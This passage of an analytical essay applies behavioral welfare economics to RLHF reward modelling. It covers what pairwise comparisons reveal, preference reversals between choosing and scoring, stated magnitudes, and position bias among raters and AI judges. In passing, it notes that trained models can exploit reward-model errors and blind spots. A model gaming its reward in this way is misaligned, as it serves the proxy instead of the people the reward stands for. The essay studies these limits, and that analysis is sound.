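# Pairwise preference data as evidence of human welfare: what behavioral welfare economics implies for reward modelling

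## How comparisons become a reward, and what economics says a choice reveals

Developers train AI language models partly on pairwise comparisons. Each comparison records which of two outputs for the same prompt a human rater picked. Developers use many of these records to fit a reward model, a program that scores each output, and then train the language model to write outputs that score highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

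Behavioral welfare economics studies when a person's choices show what is good for that person. The question arises because people choose differently depending on how the options appear, what they notice and when they decide. In this literature, welfare means how well things go for a person. Theories differ on whether to measure it by choice, satisfied preference or experience.

Reward modelling and economics both infer what people value from what they choose. The standard reward model is a binary logit, which economists have used since the 1970s to estimate preferences from choices, as Rawat explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026). Economists' findings about the gap between choice and welfare may therefore apply to reward models, but how far they apply depends on how closely a rater's label resembles the choices that economists study.

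### From a comparison to a trained model

Most later work follows the three-stage procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave six to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons. In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored each answer in place of the raters, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

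A single preference record doesn't show why a person preferred one answer to another. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so it is worth checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer. The training record consists of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. It doesn't show whether the participant cared about the right name, the full sentences or the note of caution.

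To turn such records into numbers, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of output A. The probability that a rater picks A over B then depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being picked. The difference between the rewards of A and B equals the natural logarithm of the odds that raters pick A. If they pick A 75% of the time, the odds are three to one and the difference is ln 3, about 1.1. If they pick A 90% of the time, the difference is ln 9, about 2.2. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded picks most probable.

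Training can turn a small preference in the comparisons into a large one in the outputs. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, because a model that moves far enough may find outputs that score well only through the reward model's errors. As Rawat sets out, ideal training with this penalty would multiply the starting probability of each output by exp(reward/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty, and rescale the results to sum to one. For the pair with a reward difference of ln 3, this triples the odds of A against B when τ = 1, and multiplies them by three to the tenth power, about 59,000, when τ = 0.1. Real training only approximates this ideal, but a feature that wins three comparisons in four can still end up in nearly every output. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model,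 is based on the same formula.

### What the numbers leave open

Comparisons determine only differences in reward. Adding 5 to every output's reward leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. The added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because each comparison pairs two outputs for the same prompt. In a small worked example by Rawat, the recovered rewards are 0.76 too low in one situation and 0.10 too high in another, yet every predicted comparison is correct. A high score is therefore no evidence that an answer is good in itself. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. The comparisons alone also don't show whether the writer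 of one prompt fared better than the writer of another, which an analyst would need to know before adding up welfare across people.

The comparisons also don't determine the scale of the rewards unless the analyst fixes the amount of randomness in raters' choices. If the true gap in quality between A and B doubled and raters' choices became twice as random, the win rate would still be 75% and the fitted difference would still be 1.1. A reward difference therefore measures how reliably raters pick one output over the other, which may have little to do with how much better that output is for anyone. For example, a spelling mistake that every rater spots can produce a larger gap than a serious error that half of them miss.

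Very different groups of raters can also produce the same 75%. Every rater may mildly prefer A, or three quarters may strongly prefer A while the rest strongly prefer B, or all of them may pick whichever answer is on the left, in a dataset where A was on the left three times out of four. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. They add that the usual statistical models cannot distinguish such a preference from answers given without one, or from choices that follow wording and position. Developers often cannot observe the 75% directly. In the InstructGPT project, most comparisons had a label from only one contractor, so the reward model had to infer win rates by pooling similar pairs.

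The Bradley–Terry model also imposes a consistency that people may lack. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds multiply, so A must beat C 90% of the time. Suppose instead that C beats A 75% of the time, forming a cycle. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the best fit gives all three outputs the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, losing a strong pattern in the data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the general result in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* If the true win rates fit the Bradley–Terry form and the reward model is flexible enough to express them, ideal fitting recovers them for the pairs that the data cover. Otherwise, it finds the closest set of win rates that does fit, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often, so the reward depends on which pairs the developer chose to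 compare as well as on what the raters thought.

### Where comparisons stand in 2026

Comparisons are now one source of reward among several. For mathematics and programming, developers often use verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. In AI feedback, a language model labels the pairs instead of a human rater. Anthropic's Constitutional AI has a model judge outputs against a short list of written principles. These last two methods change the source of the labels but leave the fitting largely as it was. Rawat observes that the resulting preferences then trace back to the labelling model's training or to the developer's choice of principles, rather than to a sample of people. Whether the reward tracks anyone's welfare is still an open question, and there is even less human choice to use as evidence.

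Human comparisons matter most where there is no single correct answer. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model, and asks which is better, which no program can check. People also use comparisons to evaluate finished models. Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes between two answers, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within eight months of launching its service for businesses, according to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. Reward models can also be used for reranking a model's candidate answers, filtering data and automated evaluation, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026).

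### Revealed preference

Economists once explained demand by utility, a quantity inside the consumer that nobody could observe. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to start from what people buy. If a shopper could have afforded tea and bread but bought coffee and cake, the purchase reveals a preference for coffee and cake. This approach, called revealed preference, requires choices to be consistent. Under Samuelson's weak axiom, a person who picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available. The shopper would violate the axiom by buying the tea and bread next week with both baskets still affordable. Later economists extended the test from pairs to longer chains, and Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 exactly when a finite list of purchases could have come from someone maximizing a single utility function. The Bradley–Terry model allows random variation from one pick to the next, but Rawat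 notes that it is otherwise stricter than these axioms, since it requires win rates to follow one hidden score.

Consistent choice is still some distance from welfare. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, identifies three premises with which standard welfare economics covers that distance:

- Each person is the best judge of their own well-being.
- Coherent and stable preferences govern those judgements.
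- Preferences guide choices: people who choose are trying to benefit themselves.

Together, the three premises let an economist replace a hard question about what is good for someone with an easier one about what she would choose. Bernheim imagines a policy that leads a woman called Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. Whether this is good for her looks like a matter of opinion, but under these premises it depends only on whether she would choose the salad over the sandwich, which is a matter of fact.

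Bernheim accepts only part of this foundation. He defends deferring to people's own judgement because their lives are their own and nobody else has access to their experience, but he limits this to judgements that rest on a correct understanding of the options. Suppose Norma likes bananas more than apples and apples more than pears. She may pick a yellow box because she misremembers that it holds bananas, when it actually holds pears. Her choice of box therefore doesn't deserve the respect that her taste in fruit does.

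Bernheim calls the premise of coherent, stable preferences "untenable". In his view, people weigh the different aspects of their experience when something requires an answer, rather than consulting a finished ranking. The weights can change with the circumstances, so some comparisons will have no settled result. He thinks the premise that people choose in order to benefit themselves holds well enough for choices to remain the best available guide to welfare.

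Another defence of choice needs no theory of the chooser's psychology. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define welfare directly in terms of choice, so that "x is better than y" means that the person chooses x over y. This avoids the search for hidden true preferences, but it makes conflicting choices a more serious problem, because no deeper fact can settle the conflict.

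### Ancillary conditions and choice reversals

Suppose a man orders Friday's lunch on Monday and picks the salad. Another week he orders from the same menu on Friday, at the counter, and picks the burger. Bernheim and Rangel call the time of ordering an ancillary condition, which is a feature of the choice situation that may change what a person picks but that an analyst does not count as relevant to welfare. Other examples are the layout of a menu, a default option and an arbitrary number that someone mentions beforehand. A choice reversal occurs when a person picks x over y under one ancillary condition and y over x under another, as the man does here.

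Bernheim and Rangel object to removing the conflict by treating "salad ordered on Monday" and "salad ordered on Friday" as different goods. An analyst could do this with every feature of every situation, and then each option would occur in only one situation and no choice could guide any other. As a test, they propose imagining that someone else makes the decision on the person's behalf and seeing which features remain. A car's colour remains, because the person will still drive a red or green car, but the moment at which the person chose drops out, because that person no longer chooses.

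The test sorts the features of a pairwise comparison fairly well. An answer's position on the left or right of the rater's screen is an ancillary condition, because it disappears once the trained model gives a user a single answer. Length still matters to the user, who has to read the whole answer, so removing its influence requires a different argument. One option is to appeal to preference purification, the attempt to reconstruct what a person would have preferred without errors of reasoning, attention or self-control.

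Identifying an ancillary condition does not show which choice to trust. One might trust Monday's order because the man was away from temptation when he made it, or Friday's because he properly appreciated the burger only then. Bernheim and Rangel hold that choices alone cannot decide between these views. An analyst who favors Monday's order needs some other reason to drop Friday's from the welfare-relevant domain, the set of choices that count as guidance. Without such a reason, the analyst can use Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation, which ranks x above y only if the person never picks y when x is available.

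### How a label differs from a choice

The economic arguments so far concern people who choose for themselves and get what they choose. Raters mostly do neither. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what each prompt's writer had wanted, and acknowledge that the contractors may have guessed wrong because they could not see where or why anyone would use the answer. This weakens the case for deferring to raters. Bernheim's two grounds for deference, that a person's life is their own and that their experience is private, support deferring to the user but give the rater no special standing to judge what is good for that user.

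Raters also work to written instructions. The InstructGPT researchers wrote the guidelines, settled unclear cases in a shared chat room and favoured applicants whose labels agreed with the researchers' own. They concluded that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this role extension, because raters apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide. In Coyne's other two roles, raters either provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or hold authority as a representative group whose verdict counts because of who its members are. Anthropic's early work comes closer to the evidence role, as its researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Instructions often leave the role unclear, and Coyne suspects that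 the resulting labels mix attempts to follow company policy with personal opinion and guesses about the public. None of the three roles involves raters choosing for their own benefit.

Finally, the rater does not live with the result. Someone who labels a medical answer as better will not take the medicine it recommends. The rater is paid for the label, and continued work often depends on labelling as the client wishes. Strictly, revealed preference shows only that the rater preferred submitting this label to submitting the other under those terms.

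Bernheim makes a related point about happiness surveys. When people choose for themselves, they weigh everything that matters to them to get the better option, which is also the aim of an adviser on their welfare. Their reasons for answering a question in a particular way may be quite different. For example, Norma says at a party that wine would make her happier than soda, but she takes the soda because she has to drive home. By this standard, most labels are more like survey answers than choices. Bernheim still sees a use for such answers, which can help predict what well-informed people would choose where nobody can observe the choice itself. Labels could serve welfare analysis in the same way, provided someone checks them against what users choose.

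Some comparisons are closer to the choices economists study. ChatGPT has shown users two answers to their own question side by side and asked which they prefer. These users follow no guidelines and have a use for the answer, but they do not yet know how acting on it will turn out.

### Three claims about a reward model

A developer who calls a reward model good may mean that it predicts labels, that it measures quality under a guideline, or that it measures welfare, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

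Prediction is the easiest to test. The developer sets some comparisons aside and counts how often the reward model favours the output that the rater picked. Disagreement among raters limits how high this score can go. Contractors on the InstructGPT project agreed with each other about 73% of the time. At that rate of agreement, even a perfect model of the rater pool will match a single rater's label on at most 84% of pairs. The limit falls to 73% if the raters split evenly on some pairs and are unanimous on the rest. Good prediction also guarantees little about the trained language model. *Preference learning in shades of gray* summarizes research showing that an accurate reward model can still have blind spots, which training then exploits.

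A claim about quality under a guideline needs evidence that raters understood the guideline and could apply it. Papers sometimes skip this step. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, reports that its reward model agrees well with human judgements and infers that the model reliably signals how well an answer satisfies the instruction. This inference fails whenever raters share a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. A reward model that learns this habit will predict labels better while becoming a worse measure of accuracy. Expert review or fact-checking can expose the problem without a theory of welfare.

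Only the welfare claim needs the arguments of behavioral welfare economics. It holds only if labels reflect what users would choose for themselves, and if those choices, made under suitable conditions, reflect what is good for them. Rawat similarly argues that optimizing for preferences is not welfare analysis unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation, meaning an account of how the labels arose from what people value. Many researchers claim less. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe reward models as targets for optimization rather than accurate representations of human values, and some proposals abandon preference as the target altogether.

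The distinction hardly matters for the question about the South African president, because the participant preferred the accurate answer, which was very probably also the more useful one. It does matter when a student asks for help with an essay. Raters may reliably prefer a finished essay to a set of hints, and a guideline that rewards carrying out the request will support that preference. The finished essay may still leave the student worse off if they wanted to learn to write, but perhaps not if they only needed to hand something in, and the comparison would look the same in either case.

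## Choosing between two answers and scoring them separately

A developer can ask a rater to pick the better of two answers, or to score each answer on its own. If both tasks measure one underlying preference, the answer that wins the comparison should also get the higher score. Psychologists tested the same prediction with gambles around 1970, and it failed.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

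Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. One pair looked like this:

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The average payoff is $3.95 for the safe bet and $3.94 for the long shot. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named a price for each, either the least they would accept to sell it or the most they would pay to buy it. Someone who prefers the safe bet should price it higher. In the first experiment, students who had chosen the safe bet priced the long shot higher 83% of the time.

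| Experiment | Students | Price | Stakes | Chose safe bet but priced long shot higher | Chose long shot but priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

Each percentage is a share of the times students chose that bet. In the third experiment, students played the bets on a roulette wheel and took home between 80 cents and $8. An experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave final ones. Students also had a reason to name honest prices, because the experimenter drew a random offer and bought the bet if the offer reached their price. Asking too much risked missing a good offer, and asking too little risked selling too cheaply.

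The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding, and in 1979 reported that they had reproduced it.

These reversals can cost money. One student whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed had chosen the safe bet three times out of three, yet his final prices were 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400, leaving him 150 points poorer with neither bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students from the third experiment and pressed them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this cycle of trades, and two refused to change anything.

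### Constructed preferences, a biased task, or noise

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people use different methods for the two tasks. To price an attractive bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually by too little. To choose between bets, they can compare the chances, prizes and losses directly. The second experiment, with 49 pairs, supports this account. The larger the long shot's prize relative to the safe bet's, the more often students priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but prize size was almost unrelated to their choices (−0.03). The possible losses strongly predicted choices (0.82) but not prices.

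Slovic later developed this idea into the theory of constructed preference, which holds that people often have no ready-made ranking. They work one out when asked, and the question influences how they do it. If this is right, there may be no true preference behind the conflicting answers for an analyst to find.

A less radical explanation is that people have a stable preference and one of the tasks, most likely pricing, distorts it. In the first experiment, the average selling price of a long shot was $3.56 above its average payoff, while the average for safe bets was about 7 cents below theirs. Some economists who study price lists, in which people make a column of choices between a gamble and rising sums of money, also consider a single direct choice more trustworthy. An analyst who accepts this has a reason to drop prices from the welfare-relevant domain and keep choices.

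Random error is a third possible explanation. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version, in which each student has one true preference per pair and misreports it with one fixed probability when choosing and another when pricing. No combination of true preferences and error rates fitted their results. The closest fit had true preferences split evenly, which would make the two kinds of inconsistency equally common, but in the first experiment the two kinds made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all responses.

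O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, give random error a better chance. In their model, a person has a single true value v for a gamble. When choosing between the gamble and a sure sum y, the person takes the sum if y is at least v plus a random error. When pricing the gamble, the person reports v plus a different random error. Both errors average zero, but one may be larger than the other. If F_c and F_v are the cumulative distributions of the errors in choosing and pricing, then:

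P(take the sure sum y) = F_c(y − v)

P(price the gamble below y) = F_v(y − v)

Suppose a woman's true value for a gamble is $10, and she can have $8 instead. Her errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $4 when she chooses and $2 when she prices. She will take the $8 in 31% of choices but price the gamble below $8 only 16% of the time. She looks more cautious when choosing, even though her true value is the same in both tasks. If the offer is $12, she looks less cautious when choosing, because she takes the money in 69% of choices but prices the gamble below $12 84% of the time.

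Unequal percentages therefore do not prove that preferences are unstable. If errors are equally likely in either direction, stable preferences require only that both percentages fall on the same side of 50%. The same rule holds for a group if people's true values are also spread symmetrically and are unrelated to the size of their errors.

The new test makes the older evidence against stable preferences look much weaker. In 323 earlier experiments collected by O'Donoghue and colleagues, the usual test, which checks whether the two percentages are equal, rejects stable preferences in 56% of cases, while the new test rejects them in 20%. In 424 newer experiments, the figures are 56% and 12%. However, the new test is easy to pass. Even the first experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic would pass it, because 51% of choices favored the safe bet, which is too close to 50% to put the two percentages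 clearly on opposite sides of it.

The newer experiments recorded choices and prices from the same people, which allows a more demanding test. Assuming normal distributions, O'Donoghue and colleagues found different average values for choosing and pricing in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. The differences had no consistent direction. People were more cautious when choosing between a gamble and a sure sum than when pricing the gamble if it had two outcomes, but less cautious if it had three. Some of the differences may have been found only because the normality assumption was wrong, since the prices people named were not symmetrically distributed.

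Noise probably explains a good part of the reversals, but it does not explain why prizes affected prices while losses affected choices. In the first experiment, the students rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and the average was about 3 whether or not they later reversed it, so they were not close to indifferent. The task does seem to affect the answer, but raw reversal rates exaggerate the effect, and it may not go in the same direction in a new setting.

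### Comparing and scoring the same outputs

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for the same conflict among raters. Raters scored individual answers by Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, on a scale of 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, harmlessness and overall impression. Separately, raters compared the same answers in pairs and could call a pair equal. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons, so that an answer with a 5 beat one with a 4. The two formats gave different results for about 59% of the 500 pairs.

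Most of these differences involved ties. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. The formats produced opposite winners in 14% of pairs, but that is about a third of the pairs in which both produced a winner.

Much of the disagreement could also be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues checked how often a fourth rater's comparison matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring their results for the two formats the same way gives about 63%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the first compares a single rater with a majority, but they give little sign that changing the format adds much to the disagreement already present among raters. The pairs with conflicting results were also closer in quality, as one would expect if random error were responsible.

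The paper's explanations of individual cases don't show a clear pattern either. Its abstract describes raters who scored denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. In an example from the main text, however, raters who compared the answers preferred the denser one, while those who scored it marked it down for density and for departing from the instructions. Patterns were easier to find in the gamble experiments because each pair contained an identifiable safe bet and long shot. A similar study of raters would need to sort pairs by some feature, such as length or tone, and test whether raters favor that feature more in one format than the other.

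The choice of format also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. They measured how often the chosen answers beat those of an older OpenAI model. When people judged by comparison, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. A developer who uses comparisons for both training and evaluation may therefore overestimate the advantage of training on them.

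AI judges now do much of this work, and more recent evidence concerns them. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports on language models that scored each answer ten times. At least one in five scores differed from the judge's most common score for that answer. The scores also bunched near the top of the scale, so ties were frequent. Some judges' scores averaged between 7 and 8 even for answers that had lost a comparison. These are reasons to distrust a single score from a model, but a human rater's scores may have different problems.

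### Which format is better evidence of welfare

Bernheim and Rangel's test from the previous section does not favor either format. A user normally reads one answer, without comparing it to another or scoring it. The rival answer and the scale are both ancillary conditions, so an analyst needs another reason to trust one format over the other.

People usually prefer comparisons to scores because they consider comparisons easier and therefore more reliable. Comparisons probably are easier, because a rater can choose between two poems without the difficult step of deciding what would make a poem worth 5 out of 7. Raters in the study by Bansal and colleagues gave about 80% of answers a score above 4. Their scores tied in 41% of pairs, while their direct comparisons ended in ties 31% of the time.

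Choosing between two answers isn't necessarily more reliable than scoring them separately just because it is easier. In the data from O'Donoghue and colleagues, people's choices between gambles were about twice as variable as the prices they put on them. This shows that an easy question can produce noisy responses, though the result may not carry over to raters, since gambles pay in dollars and answers have no natural unit.

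Raters can also be reliable without being accurate if they share a mistake. In the first gambling experiment, 70% of students never priced a safe bet above the long shot it was paired with, while most chose the safe bet in some pairs and the long shot in others. The prices were more consistent than the choices, but if Lichtenstein and Slovic are right, that was because most students made the same mistake when pricing.

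Comparison is better suited to cases where two answers are similar and the developer wants to know which to encourage, while scoring can record that both answers are poor. If a person asks how to treat a burn and both answers recommend something harmful, the comparison still produces a winner and doesn't record that neither answer would help.

A sensible correction is to collect both comparisons and separate scores for a sample of outputs, ideally from the same raters and more than once. If answers with a certain feature reliably win comparisons but get lower scores when rated separately, the developer can ask experts or users which result to believe. Discarding every pair on which the formats disagree is harder to justify, because it would mostly remove close calls and because raters can make the same mistake in both formats.

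### How much better one answer is

Even perfectly reliable comparisons don't show how much better one answer is than the other. Economists call information about order alone ordinal, and information about the size of differences cardinal. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that the lack of cardinal information can lead a developer to choose the wrong model.

Two models, A and B, give different answers to three prompts. A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, and B improves the style of the other two answers, so A wins one comparison and B wins two. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement 0.2, which makes A better by 99.6. If the first prompt were instead a trivia question and A's correction were worth only 0.1, B would be better by 0.3. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so any training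 method that uses only those comparisons must pick the same model both times, and in one case that model is the worse one. The general proof uses the same argument with two models that each do better on one of two prompts.

The theorem doesn't matter when one model is at least as good as the alternatives on every prompt, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that trade-offs are common in practice. In one training run, the training loss, which measures how poorly the model fits the recorded preferences, ended higher than it began for 27% of the examples they tracked. A higher loss doesn't necessarily mean a worse answer, but improvement was clearly uneven.

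The theorem also assumes that each comparison gives the correct order. If raters instead made random errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, enough repeated comparisons would reveal the size of each difference. Whitfill and Slocum rightly reply that most pairs have only one label and that, as with the spelling mistake in the previous section, an improvement can be obvious without being important. They add that their raters' stated values do not follow the logistic distribution that Bradley–Terry implies. This is weaker evidence, because the model restricts the randomness of choices within a pair but allows differences in reward to have any distribution across pairs.

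Their proposed correction is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs and reported that it took roughly 6–10% longer than comparison alone. Because some people name larger sums than others, the researchers divided each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. For example, the resulting value was high (6.34) for replacing an answer that was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?" with a list of common data structures, and low (0.13) for replacing one accurate explanation of the nuclear family with another.

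The method then fits rewards so that the difference between two answers' rewards matches the stated amount. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with complete and accurate data, this always selects the available model that the developer most prefers. The result applies to users' welfare only if the developer's values match theirs. The proof also assumes that an extra dollar matters equally to a person no matter how much they have already spent.

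In the most direct test, amounts helped predict which of two models raters preferred overall. Raters gave comparisons and amounts for three prompts, and the same raters then said which model they preferred. Training on amounts favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary direct preference optimization. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%.

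In a test with simulated preferences, average reward was 50% higher, but the researchers supplied the exact size of every difference, which no human rater can do. With real amounts and a full chatbot, the two methods matched raters' held-out preferences about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. The gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8% when pairs with larger stated amounts counted for more. Ordinary training did better on pairs that differed mainly in style.

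The main objection to these amounts comes from the gambling experiments. The average selling price of a long shot was $3.56 above its average payoff, while the average buying price in the second experiment was 4 cents below it. The bets and students differed between the two experiments, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the wording of the question matters. A rater might likewise name a much larger sum for giving up a better answer than for upgrading to it. Whitfill and Slocum's raters also never paid anything, so they lost no money by naming a careless or inflated amount.

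Dividing by each rater's standard deviation fixes only part of this, because it removes a tendency to name large sums for everything but not a bias that affects some items more than others. The students who set selling prices, for example, inflated the long shots but not the safe bets. With chatbot answers, raters might put a high price on whatever is easiest to imagine paying for, such as a polished business plan, and too low a price on a warning they hope never to need.

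Leaving magnitudes out also affects the result, though, because ordinary training then gives every comparison roughly equal weight. Rough amounts can still be useful when the stakes differ widely. In the medical example, raters could overstate both stylistic improvements tenfold and A would still win, by 100 to 4. In the trivia version, overstating A's correction fivefold would change the result. Stated amounts are therefore most useful for separating serious improvements from trivial ones, and poorly suited to fine adjustments.

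A developer could also avoid asking for numbers by having raters choose between packages of improvements, such as one corrected medical answer or two better-written emails. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem doesn't cover these choices, because it concerns comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Enough choices between packages would show how improvements trade off. They would still be noisy and sensitive to presentation, though, and the number of possible packages grows quickly with the number of prompts.

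## Choices that depend on the order of the options

A rater who compares two answers sees one of them first, on the left or at the top of the screen. If the rater picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first, the two labels form a choice reversal. The answers haven't changed, so they can't explain the reversal. Developers usually average over both orders. Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation would instead leave some of these pairs unranked.

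### How much order matters

The effect of order looks small in most chat data. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, and the rest were ties. Most of the gap came from pairs in which raters called one response only slightly better. In *SocialArena* (2026), a benchmark of models' social intelligence, people also voted for the second option more often than the first, by 43.63% to 39.23%.

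Order may not have caused either gap. Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Their raters also scored each response for helpfulness, and the second response got the higher score in 39.3% of tasks, against 33.9% for the first. The second responses may have been better, but the raters could see both responses while scoring, so order could have affected the scores too.

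Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the largest effect in *Copilot Arena*. They built a code editor extension that suggests two completions, one above the other. The user accepts the top one with Tab or the bottom one with Shift+Tab, and each acceptance counts as a vote. The researchers randomized which model's completion went on top, so differences in quality should have balanced out over the 11,604 votes. Users still accepted the top completion 86% of the time.

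The easier keystroke may be part of the reason, but users took a median of six seconds to accept the top completion, so most weren't pressing Tab by reflex. They took nine seconds to accept the bottom one, and longer when the two completions were similar. Similarity didn't slow them down when they accepted the top completion, which suggests that many did so without comparing the two closely.

Observing a reversal directly requires the same person to judge the same pair in both orders. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked 75 crowd workers to do this with answers to 25 prompts. Workers picked the same position both times for 20% of pairs, counting only the position for which this happened more often. This is below the 25% expected for each position if workers picked at random.

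Reversals can therefore come from order or from inconsistency. Inconsistent judges should pick the answer shown first in both orders about as often as they pick the answer shown second in both orders, while an order effect should make one of these more common. Koo and colleagues report only the higher of the two rates for people, so their result can't separate the two explanations. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports both rates for twelve AI judges. The judges picked the first answer in both orders for 15.0% of pairs and the second answer in both orders for 4.2%, which is clear evidence of an order effect.

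People are inconsistent in their preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Where they had first called one answer slightly better, they preferred it again 58.6% of the time.

### Randomizing and averaging

The usual correction is to randomize the order of the options and pool the labels. An AI judge can also judge each pair in both orders without remembering its earlier verdict. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), AI judges compared each pair in both orders, and three human raters saw each pair in random order.

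Randomizing stops order from favoring any particular model, but the effect remains in the labels. A simple way to represent it is to add a term b to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that the first answer wins = r(first) − r(second) + b

In Copilot Arena, if two equally good completions split 86 to 14 in favor of the top one, b is about 1.8. Suppose users would pick completion A over completion B 75% of the time without any order effect. With this b, A wins 95% of the time on top and 33% at the bottom, which averages to 64%. A still wins more often than B overall, as the better completion always does under this formula when both orders are equally common. But the fitted difference in reward falls from 1.1 to 0.57. Reward differences will therefore look smaller when the labels come from an interface with a stronger order effect. A developer who has recorded the positions can correct for this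 by estimating b along with the rewards.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) instead keeps only the Copilot Arena votes for the bottom completion, because those users probably looked at both. Whether this removes the bias depends on what causes it. If 72% of users always take the top completion and the rest compare fairly, the 86% figure follows, and the remaining votes favor A by the correct three to one. If every user leans towards the top completion, as in the formula above, the remaining votes favor A by more than six to one. The timing data give some support to the first explanation but are not conclusive.

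Another drawback of this filter is that the preferred completion is now always second. Unless someone shuffled the pairs again, an AI judge that always picked the second completion would agree with every vote. The original version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) contained a similar mistake. It reported 95.2% accuracy for a program that reads two replies and predicts which one people prefer, but the preferred reply always came first in the test, and the program had learned the order. On training data in random order, its accuracy was only 60–70%.

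An ordinary reward model scores each output separately, without information about position, so it can't learn this shortcut. For models that read both answers together, developers can add a copy of each record with the answers swapped and the label adjusted, as Wang and colleagues did. This keeps the model from learning to favor a position, but it doesn't correct the rater's biased choices. If someone picked the left answer only because it was on the left, the swapped record still marks that answer as better.

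### Choice situations and the welfare-relevant domain

Averaging the labels from the two orders assumes that both measure the same preference. Bernheim and Rangel don't assume that such a preference exists. Their basic unit is a generalized choice situation, written (X, d), where X is the set of available options and d is the ancillary condition. For a rater, X might be {A, B} and d might be "A on the left". C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to pick in that situation.

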